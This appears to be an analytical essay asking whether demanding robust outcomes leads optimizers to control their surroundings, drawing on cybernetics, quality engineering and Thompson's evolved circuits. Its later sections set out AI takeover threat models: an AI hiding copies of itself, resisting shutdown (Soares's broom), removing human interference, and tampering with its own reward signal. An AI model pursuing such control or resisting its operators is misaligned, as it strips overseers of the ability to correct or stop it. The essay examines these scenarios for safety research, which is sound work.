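# Whether demanding robust outcomes pushes optimizers toward controlling their wider environment

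## Three ways to protect an outcome from disturbance

A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, and a result is robust if it still comes about. Engineers demand robustness in circuits and bridges. In AI safety this raises a harder question, because the demand is placed on an optimizer, which is any process that searches among designs, policies or plans for those that score well. Examples include an evolutionary algorithm, a trained agent, a planner or a firm. Demanding robust results might keep an optimizer to the means its designers intended, but it might also reward the optimizer for taking control of its surroundings.

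An optimizer can protect an outcome from a disturbance by tolerating the disturbance, compensating for it, or removing it at its source. A disturbance is anything outside the optimizer's plan that can change whether the outcome comes about. Suppose a caretaker has to keep an office at 20 degrees through the winter, despite cold weather and colleagues who open the window. Insulating the walls lets the office tolerate the cold, so that a cold night hardly matters. A thermostat compensates by switching on the heating whenever the temperature falls. Locking the window removes one disturbance at its source, because colleagues can no longer open it.

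These methods have different limits. *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, a 2001 Principia Cybernetica Web reference page by Heylighen and Joslyn, points out that no wall, however thick, can by itself hold a room above the average outside temperature. A thermostat can, but it responds to error, so the room has to cool a little before the heating starts. An outdoor sensor would give advance warning, but it could also cause mistakes, such as turning on the heating for a cold front just as someone in the room lights an oven. A lock avoids both problems, but it does nothing about the weather and stops the colleagues from letting in air, which they may have had a reason to want.

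Heylighen and Joslyn's list of fundamental methods includes tolerating a disturbance, which they call buffering, and compensating for it by feedback or feedforward. They do not list stopping a disturbance at its source as a separate method. A game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, helps show where it fits. A disturber picks a row of the table below, then a regulator sees the choice and picks a column. The two choices determine the outcome. Ashby's table has several possible outcomes, of which the regulator wants one; this version shows only whether the regulator gets the outcome it wants.

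| Disturbance | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss | loss | win | win |
| 2 | win | loss | win | loss |
| 3 | loss | win | win | win |
| 4 | loss | loss | win | loss |
| 5 | loss | win | loss | loss |

Every row holds at least one win, so the regulator can always succeed. It can tolerate the first four disturbances by playing γ, which wins whichever of them comes. But γ loses to disturbance 5, so the regulator has to compensate by watching for a 5 and switching to β. In one of Ashby's exercises, the disturber never chooses 5, so the regulator can play γ every time and stop watching. Ashby's regulator cannot bring this about, because it has no control over the disturber's moves. An optimizer that could prevent disturbance 5 would be able to remove the disturbance and then rely on a single fixed response without watching.

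Ashby's law of requisite variety is a theorem about what compensation requires. If no response yields the same outcome for two different disturbances, toleration is impossible, and *r* disturbances and *c* responses produce at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three outcomes, and the regulator needs nine responses to force a single one. On a logarithmic scale the law is V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses. Ashby holds V_D fixed and concludes that only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum, but removal lowers it by reducing V_D.

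Factories do work on V_D. The statisticians MacKay and Steiner (1997), in *Strategies for Variability Reduction*, sort all the ways of making a manufacturing process more consistent into five strategies, and four of them fit the office. Desensitizing the process to its inputs is toleration, feedback and feedforward control are compensation, and reducing the variation in the inputs is removal. (The remaining one, inspecting the output and scrapping the bad pieces, needs many pieces to choose from and cannot save any single outcome.)

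MacKay and Steiner give the example of a plant that ground crankshafts on four machines and then polished them. The diameters varied too much. Feedback looked useless because the output showed no drift to correct. Feedforward, which meant adjusting the polishing to suit each grinder, would have created a bottleneck. The polishing step also had no settings the plant could feasibly change to make it less sensitive. The plant removed the differences between the grinders because these options had been ruled out, not because it wanted control for its own sake. It set all four to the same target, which MacKay and Steiner expected to cut the variation before polishing from about 5.2 to 1.0. Both the variation in the finished parts and the amount of scrap fell.

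MacKay and Steiner warn that eliminating or controlling the sources of variation moves responsibility upstream, possibly beyond the reach of local management. METU OpenCourseWare's *Robust Design*, a university course page, describes this approach as typical but costly, not always successful and possibly unnecessary.

The line between tolerating disturbances and removing them is also less clear than the office example suggests. Ashby counts the tortoise's shell as a passive block, but he lets the protective part include pieces of the environment, such as a rabbit's burrow. The rabbit can tolerate many disturbances there because it has taken over part of its environment.

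### Robust designs and robust outcomes

The word "robust" has two meanings. One is design robustness, which a design or policy has when it keeps working across a stated set of conditions. The *robustness* entry in the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary gives a similar definition but doesn't mention a stated set. It contrasts robustness with optimization, saying that a highly optimized system typically does very well under certain conditions and stops working when they change.

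Quality engineers have a simple model of how to get design robustness. *Reducing variation in an existing process with robust parameter design* (2009) writes it as

Y = b₀ + b₁Z + R,

where Y is the output, Z is a "noise factor" such as the varying temperature at which a foundry pours its iron, and R is everything else. If Z and R vary independently, the variance of Y is b₁²Var(Z) + Var(R). Robust parameter design looks for process settings that shrink b₁ and leave Z as it is. One of MacKay and Steiner's examples is a foundry that could not control how much sulphur its scrap iron contained. An experiment turned up a way of running the desulphurization under which the sulphur in the scrap mattered less. The weakness of the approach, they add, is that the new settings may work only under the conditions of the experiment.

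A result has outcome robustness if it has a high probability of occurring in the world as it is, despite whatever might interfere. In the model, Y also becomes more reliable when Var(Z) falls, so someone who asks only for a reliable Y has not chosen between the two routes.

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* includes something close to outcome robustness in its definition of optimization. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations on the way. The definition does not specify how the process gets past the perturbations. It is also broader than the sense of "optimizer" given above, because it includes a ball rolling into a valley, which does not search among alternatives. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, notes that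 the terminology in this area has not settled, so each author's definitions need checking.

Design robustness and outcome robustness differ only for disturbances that the caretaker can influence. Frost is a fixed disturbance, because nothing the caretaker does changes its probability. The open window is an influenceable disturbance, because a lock, a notice or a word with the manager would change how often the window is open. If every disturbance were fixed, none could be removed, and the only way to get a robust outcome would be a design or policy that copes with whatever disturbances occur.

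### Abstractions and the links they leave out

Whether robustness keeps an optimizer within bounds depends on what the bounds are. Designers reason with simplified descriptions, and in some fields they build systems to match them. Digital electronics is the standard example. Real voltages vary continuously and carry noise, and no two components are quite alike. An introductory MIT lecture (2023) explains that the world is not digital and that engineers make it behave that way.

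They do so by following a rule called the static discipline. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Circuits and Electronics*, state it as a guarantee that if the inputs to a digital system are valid, its outputs will be valid too. The sender has to meet a stricter standard than the receiver. For example, if the sender must put out at least 4 volts for a 1 and the receiver accepts anything above 3, then less than a volt of noise on the wire changes nothing. A description that engineers make a system obey in this way is a designed abstraction, and this one has toleration built in.

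Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the purpose of an abstraction is to hide the details of the implementation below it and give designers a platform to work on above. The usual semantics of software hides how long a program takes to run, but timing matters a great deal in fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers sit between the pilot's commands and the plane. Lee concludes that every abstraction layer has failed the aircraft designer.

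A coupling is a causal link between two parts of a system. Every model leaves some couplings out, and these are the designers' neglected couplings. In 1962, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why such omissions usually do no harm. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures vary widely throughout the building at first, each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, but the whole building takes several days to even out.

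In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the others, a point restated in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025). Over longer periods, the other parts matter only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. The introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, *The architecture of complexity*, cautions that complex systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon was hoping, not showing, that these matter less.

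How weak the links must be is a question with a mathematical answer, at least for simple systems. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, took a building with two floors of two rooms each. The temperature of the first room on the first floor follows

dx₁₁/dt = f(x₁₂ − x₁₁) + ε g₁(x₂₁ − x₁₁).

Here f is the heat flow from the room next door, g₁ is the flow from the room above, and ε sets the strength of the links between floors. Bousquet and Slotine prove that, below a critical value of ε, a description that treats each floor as a unit has an error of only order ε. In their numerical example, an air conditioner meant to even out the temperatures of two rooms on different floors drives them apart because its thermostats were swapped. The critical value there is √2/7, or about 0.2. At half that value, the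 building behaved as the simple description predicts. At two and a half times that value, it had several equilibria missing from the simple description, and at five times it was often unstable.

So designers can safely ignore a weak link in the original system, but a strong search changes that system. It may compare thousands of variants and keep the one that scores best, and that variant's advantage may come from the very effect that the designers ignored because it was small. A variant may also strengthen a link, as a badly wired air conditioner can.

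A link can stay faint and still be decisive. Simon's example of a safe, which he used to explain how signs of partial progress speed up problem solving, also illustrates this. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes on average half of 100¹⁰ attempts, or fifty billion billion. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The click plays no part in how the lock is supposed to work, but it makes a practically impossible search trivial.

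### One demand, two predictions

Listening for a lock's clicks exploits a neglected coupling, but the method is fragile. It would stop working if the lock were repaired, and might fail in a noisy room. The best-known engineering example is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on physical effects outside the digital description of its chip. A plausible reason such exploits are generally fragile is that engineers only work to stabilize the effects in their model, for example by holding voltages within the limits that their abstraction needs.

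This suggests that designers could guard against exploits of this sort by demanding solutions that still work on another safe, at another temperature, and with components from another supplier. The exploits should then score badly and drop out of the search. The remaining solutions might show confinement, meaning that the optimizer's effects and means stay within the domain its designers intended.

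The opposing argument starts from the same demand for robustness. When an optimizer can influence disturbances, a very effective way to secure an outcome may be to control their source, as the lock controls the window. One possible source is the operator, a person or institution able to correct, interrupt or switch off the optimizer. If demanding robustness rewards removing disturbances at their source, it could also reward effects well outside the intended domain, and an optimizer might produce those effects by reliable means. Someone can follow this reasoning and still think the pull toward control is weak, since locks cost money and can damage goodwill, and good insulation may work nearly as well.

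The two predictions need not contradict each other, because they can concern different kinds of robustness. Suppose a firm selects heating controllers on a test rig in which a timer opens the window at random. No controller can affect the timer, so the only way to score well is to heat the room well under the conditions on the firm's list. The rig selects for design robustness. Now suppose the firm installs a system in a real office, connects it to the building's locks as well as the heating, and has it search for whatever actions make 20 degrees most likely. Locking the window can now raise the score. This kind of interference could also raise scores on the rig if its timer were on the same network as the controllers, since a controller that switched the timer off would then pass every test.

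## The case that robust solutions stay inside designed abstractions

When no controller can reach the timer on the test rig, a demand for robustness only filters designs. A design that works by an exploit depends on some physical fact, such as the stray capacitance between two neighbouring wires. If the designers test every candidate on many chips, at many temperatures and supply voltages, a design that needs one particular capacitance will fail on most of the chips, because the capacitance differs from chip to chip. A design that passes every test can depend only on facts that hold in all of them.

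Chip makers work to ensure that certain facts hold on every chip they sell, for example that a gate with valid inputs gives a valid output. The digital abstraction of the chip is a list of these facts. If no other facts hold across all the chips and conditions, any design that passes must rely only on the facts in the list. The search would then produce a digital circuit even though nobody specified that the circuit should be digital.

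Testing each candidate on several chips can filter out exploits that work on only some chips, even if the designers don't know the exploits exist. If an exploit works on a fraction *p* of chips, and the designers test each candidate on *n* chips picked independently, the exploit passes every test with probability *pⁿ*. An exploit that works on half of all chips passes five tests about 3% of the time and ten tests about 0.1% of the time.

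### Why exact voltages stop mattering

Digital logic is the most favourable example for this argument, because engineers can say exactly how it gets rid of the things that vary. Take a 5-volt chip with the earlier limits for a 1, at least 4 volts from the sender and above 3 at the receiver. For a 0, let the sender put out at most 1 volt and the receiver accept anything below 2. The noise margins are the gaps between what senders must meet and what receivers accept:

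NM_H = V_OH − V_IH = 4 − 3 = 1 volt

NM_L = V_IL − V_OL = 2 − 1 = 1 volt

Here V_OH and V_OL are the sender's limits for a 1 and a 0, and V_IH and V_IL are the receiver's.

Suppose a 1 passes down a chain of ten gates that repeat their input, with up to 0.8 volts of noise on each wire. A gate that sends 4 volts delivers at least 3.2 to the next gate, which must then send at least 4, so the error never builds up. If the gates were replaced with analogue amplifiers that copied their input voltage exactly, the errors on the ten wires could add up to 8 volts, more than the supply voltage.

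To manage this, a gate has to shrink some voltage differences and amplify others. Any input between 3 and 5 volts has to come out between 4 and 5, so the gate shrinks differences within that valid range. But as the input rises from 2 to 3 volts, the output has to climb from at most 1 volt to at least 4, so the gate multiplies differences by at least three on average. Designers let signals pass through this middle band but not stay there. A circuit that operated in the band would amplify small differences between chips along with its signal.

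There is a physical reason to expect exploits of digital hardware to be fragile. Gates suppress variation within the region that the digital abstraction covers, but they magnify it in much of the region outside.

### A circuit evolved on one chip

Thompson's best-known experiment shows that a search can leave the valid range when its tests don't favor staying there. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 array of cells. The circuit had no clock and no components off the chip, so cells that respond within a few nanoseconds had to distinguish a period of a millisecond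 from one of a tenth of a millisecond, which many people thought impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and makes new ones by mixing and randomly altering the better ones. The population had 50 designs, each a string of 1,800 bits. He loaded each design onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it on the difference in its average output voltage between the two tones. Earlier runs had failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold. With the measure that worked, small analogue improvements raised a design's score, so the score depended on behaviour that the digital abstraction leaves out.

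In the first generation, the best design put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best design was roughly copying its input to its output. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output was clean. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, most of which went to testing each design for five seconds.

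To see which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. The circuit needed 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing those in one corner had small effects, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another such cell severely impaired the circuit, although the output of its logic function was not connected to anything. Two active connections also passed through that cell, but fixing its function left them in place. He suggested that the cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, both neglected couplings.

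He and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months trying to explain the circuit. Whenever the input went high, the circuit settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and they could detect no further activity until the input fell. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output correctly reflected how long the pulse had lasted. The effect did not appear in a simulation or in a copy built from separate chips. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but could not confirm it. They had more success explaining the unconnected cells, which lay along signal paths whose delays mattered and seemed to fine-tune those delays.

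The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred in the laboratory during the run. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was at the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. The circuit could measure time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

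When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the design that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another design in the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

These results support the claim that exploits depend on accidents of the test conditions, but they also show that the loss when conditions change can be mild and quick to repair. A safeguard that relies on this fragility assumes that the optimizer stops searching once it leaves the test bench, because continued search can adapt the solution to the new conditions. Engineers have treated this as a benefit, since a circuit that can be evolved again doesn't have to tolerate every condition in advance. Adrian Stoica's group found that evolved multipliers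 and logic gates got worse or failed at extreme temperatures, and that evolving them again at those temperatures restored them in every case. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a plan to redesign circuits in place during missions, where electronics may face temperatures below −220°C or above 470°C.

### Selecting across several chips

The tone discriminator's temperature tolerance matched the range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, so varying other conditions might produce tolerance for those too. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and scoring it on its ability to work under all these conditions. He thought there was good reason to believe an evolutionary search could be made to generalize more easily than to specialize.

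Thompson had already made a similar proposal about faults in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, where he suggested making fault tolerance part of the task instead of adding spare parts afterwards. His test case was an evolved robot controller. He also described how a search might produce some tolerance even when the task doesn't require it. A genetic algorithm tends to settle on designs whose near variants also score well, because a design that almost any mutation ruins leaves few good descendants. If a hardware fault has much the same effect as a mutation, a design that withstands mutations will withstand the fault. This may also be why the tone discriminator ended up with so few working cells, since a mutation to a cell that does nothing can't do harm.

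Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, put the plan into practice on a smaller scale. He further evolved the final population from the tone experiment, using five chips instead of one. He listed the conditions that had affected the original circuit and defined an "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which he wanted circuits to work. It covered temperature, power supply, differences in fabrication, packaging, the surrounding electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. The five chips operated at the limits of this envelope. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, but testing at the limits could not guarantee that a circuit would work everywhere within them. Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, presented the approach as a general strategy, with the robustness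 tailored to the task, the circuit and the medium.

The result that most favours the argument came two years later, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000). Thompson and Layzell again evolved a circuit under a range of conditions, but this time they supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and in a digital simulator, which models only logic values and delays, it behaved exactly as it did on the chip. The tone discriminator had failed this kind of test. The search had produced a digital circuit even though nothing in the set-up required one.

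This is close to what the argument predicts, but it is only one design. It was also tested under more varied conditions than the 1996 circuit and had a clock, which the earlier circuit lacked. The clock gave it a stable measure of time, which the earlier circuit had to extract from stray physical effects. Some of the shift toward digital behaviour may therefore have come from the clock rather than the demand for robustness. Evolving circuits across the same range of chips and temperatures, with and without a clock, would separate the two effects. I think both helped, since evolution can more easily drop an unreliable timer when a reliable one is available.

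The simulation also showed many transient signals of a kind that conventional design avoids. Engineers usually add further rules to the digital description, such as letting feedback act only at the ticks of a clock, so that they can understand a large circuit one part at a time. The evolved circuit stayed within the digital description but did not follow engineers' usual methods. Demanding robustness may therefore lead a search back to designs that rely on what manufacturers guarantee, but still produce a circuit that designers would struggle to check.

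### Varying a simulated world

Roboticists apply the same idea to trained controllers and call it domain randomization. They train a controller in a simulator and randomly change settings such as friction, mass, lighting and sensor delay for each practice run, hoping the real world will fall within the range they covered. A controller that relies on one exact value of friction does badly on most runs. Didier Keymeulen and colleagues did something similar with evolved robot circuits, exposing them to as many simulated environments as possible.

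Varying a simulator's settings does not weed out designs that depend on something every version of the simulator has in common. John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a widely used circuit simulator, but had trouble building them because SPICE allows currents far higher than real components can carry. The group also evolved its circuits for exactly 27°C. Varying the simulated temperature would have weeded out designs that work only at 27°C, but not those that rely on impossibly high currents, which SPICE allows at any temperature.

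One remedy is to vary the model as well as its settings. Stoica's group had circuits that worked on real hardware but sometimes failed in simulation, the opposite of Koza's problem. The group began testing some circuits of each generation in simulation and others on hardware, so that a lineage relying on the quirks of either would tend to do badly. This seems much more effective at removing simulator exploits than randomizing the settings, because the tests no longer all share the flaws in the simulator's equations. However, it requires access to real hardware, which people often use simulators to avoid.

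Variation can also fail because the search never finds a general solution. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers while testing it on only some of the possible inputs. Neither a fixed set of test cases nor a fresh random set in each generation produced a general multiplier, even though changing the set would have eliminated any shortcut that worked only on a single set. Thompson's chips gave a more encouraging result, possibly because a circuit that works at one temperature needs little change to work at another, whereas a circuit that gets some products right may be little closer to getting the rest right.

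### Robust circuits outside the digital abstraction

The argument also works only if the designers' list of dependable facts is complete, and research centred on Trondheim in Norway gives reason to doubt that it is. In the early 2000s Pauline Haddow, Morten Hartmann and Julian Miller were looking for electronics that would survive faults. They pointed out that digital gates cope well with small changes in voltage, but systems built from those gates are fragile when a gate gets stuck at 0 or 1. Noise margins don't help with a stuck gate, because its output is a valid voltage but the wrong one, and every gate that receives it will pass the error on.

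The researchers took another approach from living things, which tolerate a great deal of damage although their cells vary much more than factory-made components do. They therefore relaxed the digital abstraction, evolving adders and multipliers in a simulator where signals carried noise, gates could fail, and circuits could use voltages between the digital levels. They then tested the evolved circuits under other combinations of noise and gate failure. In one set of experiments, the search readily produced novel circuits, some surprisingly efficient.

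In these experiments, the demand for robustness was a reason to leave the digital abstraction. The abstraction protects against the disturbances its designers had in mind, so someone who demands protection against different ones may find better solutions outside it. The experiments show that a circuit can be robust without staying inside the designers' abstraction, but not that a fault-tolerant circuit has to be non-digital, since engineers also get fault tolerance by adding spare digital parts.

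Evolved analogue circuits support the same conclusion, though they have no digital rule to break and no digital noise margins to rely on. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, evolved circuits to withstand partial short-circuits and partial disconnections of varying severity. Designs that rely on spare parts often have a single point of failure, such as the switch that brings in the spare, but the evolved circuits had none. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022) reports circuits that compute square roots and natural logarithms and are robust to the failure of a component.

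A defender can accept all of this and still keep much of the original claim. The Trondheim circuits went beyond the digital description, but they stayed inside a simulator that offered only gates, wires and noise. They did not draw on the power supply of a neighbouring machine, and the researchers had deliberately allowed the voltages the circuits used. The experiments therefore count against the view that robustness leads back to one particular abstraction, but they provide little evidence about whether robust solutions stay inside the environment their designers provide.

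### Dependable links that nobody authorized

Testing on many chips eliminates unreliable couplings, meaning ones that change or disappear from one test to another. Designers who want confinement worry about unauthorized couplings, meaning ones they did not intend the optimizer to use. These two properties are separate, and all four combinations exist, but they are easy to confuse in the tone discriminator because its stray effects were both unreliable and unauthorized.

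| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreliable** | a specified sensor with a loose connector | stray capacitance between two cells |
| **Dependable** | an ordinary logic wire | an open network connection, or a person who answers every request |

Variation removes designs that depend on anything in the top row, including sensors that the designers wanted the optimizer to use. It has almost no effect on the bottom row. An exploit that works 99% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five independent tests, a 90% chance of passing ten, and a 50% chance of passing 69.

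Adding tests can even increase an exploit's advantage over the intended method. Suppose an office heating system can send messages, and the building manager turns up the boiler whenever it asks. The designers wanted the system to use its own valves and thermostats. That method works in 90% of conditions, while asking the manager works in 99%. On a single test the two methods score almost the same, but over ten tests the intended method passes every one about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for asking the manager. Asking the manager is more robust because a person can deal with a jammed valve, a power cut or a broken sensor, including problems the designers didn't anticipate. Selecting hard for robustness would therefore favour the exploit.

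Physical couplings can be dependable too. Circuits evolved under physical tests can use a wide range of what *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* calls "environmental invariants", without the experimenter having to specify them. The radio in the title came from an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One circuit instead picked up a signal from a nearby computer. As long as that computer stays on, its signal is an invariant of the laboratory, so testing the circuit on five chips at the same bench would not reveal the dependence. Tests are independent only with respect to the conditions that differ between them, so testing in another building would be more informative here than testing a hundred more chips.

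The defender's best reply is that dependable links to the wider environment are usually known. Stray capacitances are too numerous to list, so nobody could write a rule against each one. But a network connection works reliably because somebody installed it and maintains it, so an administrator can unplug it. Similarly, a person who reliably answers requests is someone the designers can identify and tell which requests to refuse. On this view, variation rules out solutions that rely on the countless physical accidents, and the designers guard the few dependable links that remain.

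Designers can also use variation to discourage an optimizer from relying on a dependable resource, by deliberately making that resource unreliable during testing. If the rig cuts the network in a random half of its tests, a design that needs the network passes five tests only about 3% of the time, the same as an exploit that works on half of all chips. This seems to be the most practical form of the argument, and it changes the advice from "demand robustness" to "demand robustness against losing each thing the optimizer should not need".

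That advice fails if the list leaves something out. The computer's owners surely knew it was in the laboratory, but they could still fail to recognize it as a possible part of a circuit. Some links are also hard to cut because people want them for other reasons. An office may need its heating system to call the manager when a pipe bursts, and a test that rewards the system for doing without the manager could teach it not to call. Rules about which messages are acceptable would help, but someone has to write and enforce them, and a design can pass every test while using a permitted message for a purpose nobody foresaw.

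The reply also depends on the guards staying where the designers put them. Thompson's circuits could not adjust the equipment that set their temperature. An optimizer that can act on the equipment, or on the people who set the guards, can bypass the guards, just as a heating controller could switch off a timer it could access.

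## The case that securing an outcome means controlling what could disturb it

The argument for expecting optimizers to take control of their surroundings is that an optimizer that ranks plans by their chance of success will prefer a plan that removes a disturbance to an otherwise identical plan that leaves it in place. For example, a heating controller that searches for ways to keep a room warm has a reason to switch off the test rig's timer if doing so makes a warm room more likely. People can disturb almost any outcome, so plans that leave less up to them should often rank higher.

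Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Their argument appears in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is hard to predict what such an AI would ultimately want, but easier to predict what it would want along the way, just as most drivers need fuel wherever they are going. One of these intermediate aims is reliability, meaning that the AI would prefer plans more likely to achieve its goals. Other things being equal, it would therefore prefer faster plans, because a plan that takes a week leaves less time for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would also prefer, where possible, plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

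The preferences for short plans and for plans that need few people both follow from arithmetic. If a plan has a 1% chance of being ruined each year, it succeeds about 99.98% of the time if it takes a week and about 37% of the time if it takes a hundred years. If each person independently has a 95% chance of cooperating, a plan that needs ten people succeeds about 60% of the time, and one that needs two succeeds about 90% of the time.

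The calculation about people counts the ways they can make the plan fail but leaves out the ways they can help it recover. The building manager who turns up the boiler on request can also help when something else fails, so a heating system without him would be less reliable unless it could handle such failures itself. Reliability therefore favours direct control only once the optimizer can replace the help it gives up. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that could eventually do everything its human helpers do, and do it better, but they expect it might start by hiring people for small, unsuspicious tasks and depend on them until it had its own factories and supply chains.

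Yudkowsky and Soares also list strategies they came up with by imagining themselves in the AI's position, and they expect the AI's own strategies to be at least as useful. The AI might hide copies of itself, for example in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and later take away people's ability to interfere with it or build a rival. Preventing people from building a rival removes a possible disturbance, while a hidden copy lets the AI tolerate one, since the AI would survive a shutdown elsewhere without having to stop it. An optimizer can therefore escape its operators' control even if it only tolerates what they do.

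### Limited goals and unlimited effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with a limited goal, such as making at least a million paperclips, might not stop once it has made them. The AI can judge whether it has succeeded only from its senses and memory, and a sensible reasoner never assigns zero probability to having misperceived or misremembered. Making more paperclips slightly raises the chance that there really are a million. The AI has no other goal, so there is "nothing to be lost by continuing paperclip production".

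Changing the goal to exactly a million would stop the overproduction, but the AI could still recount the paperclips, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to search for mistakes it might have missed. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 does not help, because the AI can still doubt that the number is in that range. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point with an order for ten paperclips. Bostrom also doubts that telling the AI to settle for a 95% chance of success would be enough.

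If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, a plan's expected value equals its probability of success. A further check that raises this probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999991 adds 0.0000001 to the expected value. Stopping adds nothing, so the AI would run the check unless doing so used up something it valued at more than 0.0000001.

Soares makes the same argument with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to work filling a cauldron. He imagines that the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score and gives points for a full cauldron, but none for extra buckets. Even when the program estimates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, a broom with time to spare will keep fetching water, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Stopping the broom would lower its expected score, so a program that modelled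 its surroundings well enough to predict this would have an incentive to prevent people from stopping it. Soares emphasizes that the broom never rebels, because it is doing what it was programmed to do.

Soares adds that a limited goal for the whole system may not limit its parts. A system built to fill one cauldron might contain a process that tries to make memory use as efficient as possible, and that process has no natural stopping point.

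The paperclip AI recounts because it is unsure whether something has already happened. It wants better evidence, and gathering evidence doesn't require control over anyone. The broom resists Mickey because its program also has to account for what may happen next, which people can affect. Bostrom's example shows directly why an AI might want more resources. It gives the AI a reason to control people only under further conditions, for example if people own the materials it wants for its computers or might interrupt the count.

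Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two doubts, about the present and about the future, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another of the book's online resources. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy checking that the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

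One objection is that people protect things without going to such lengths. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that a diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't keep stockpiling canisters, even though nobody can be certain of tomorrow's supply. They respond that an AI would probably have many goals, and that one insatiable goal is enough to make the whole set insatiable. That goal might be one the AI can never be sure it has achieved, or it might be to defend something until the end of time against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

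This argument seems right about total effort but less so about the effort spent on any one outcome. People ignore tiny risks to their oxygen partly because they have other uses for their time and money. An AI with many goals would also have other uses for its resources, so it might build a modest fence around the car and move on. It could still use all of its resources, which would leave little for anyone else who needed them. But the wish to make one outcome certain would explain less of its behaviour than that of an AI that cares only about a red car.

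### An agent that secures its own reward

The examples so far start with an AI that has a goal in the world. In a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to more of them. Cohen and Hutter summarized the paper for The Conversation in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

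The argument begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera reads. The designers want the agent to learn to improve the world, which would raise the number. In the interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, for the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains that he includes the box because nobody can measure how good the world is, and he wants to show that a problem would remain even if someone could.

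The agent's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. Its experience fits both hypotheses, because the two numbers have always matched. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced agent would consider both possible, and would test them if it could do so without risking much reward. It could put a piece of paper with a higher number between the camera and the box. If its reward then followed the number on the paper, it would learn that only the camera's view matters, and would then try to maximize the number the camera sees.

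The agent would then want the camera to see a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce that risk. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. The fortress would help it tolerate cosmic rays, which it cannot prevent from arriving. People are a disturbance it can influence, so it could also stop them from interfering.

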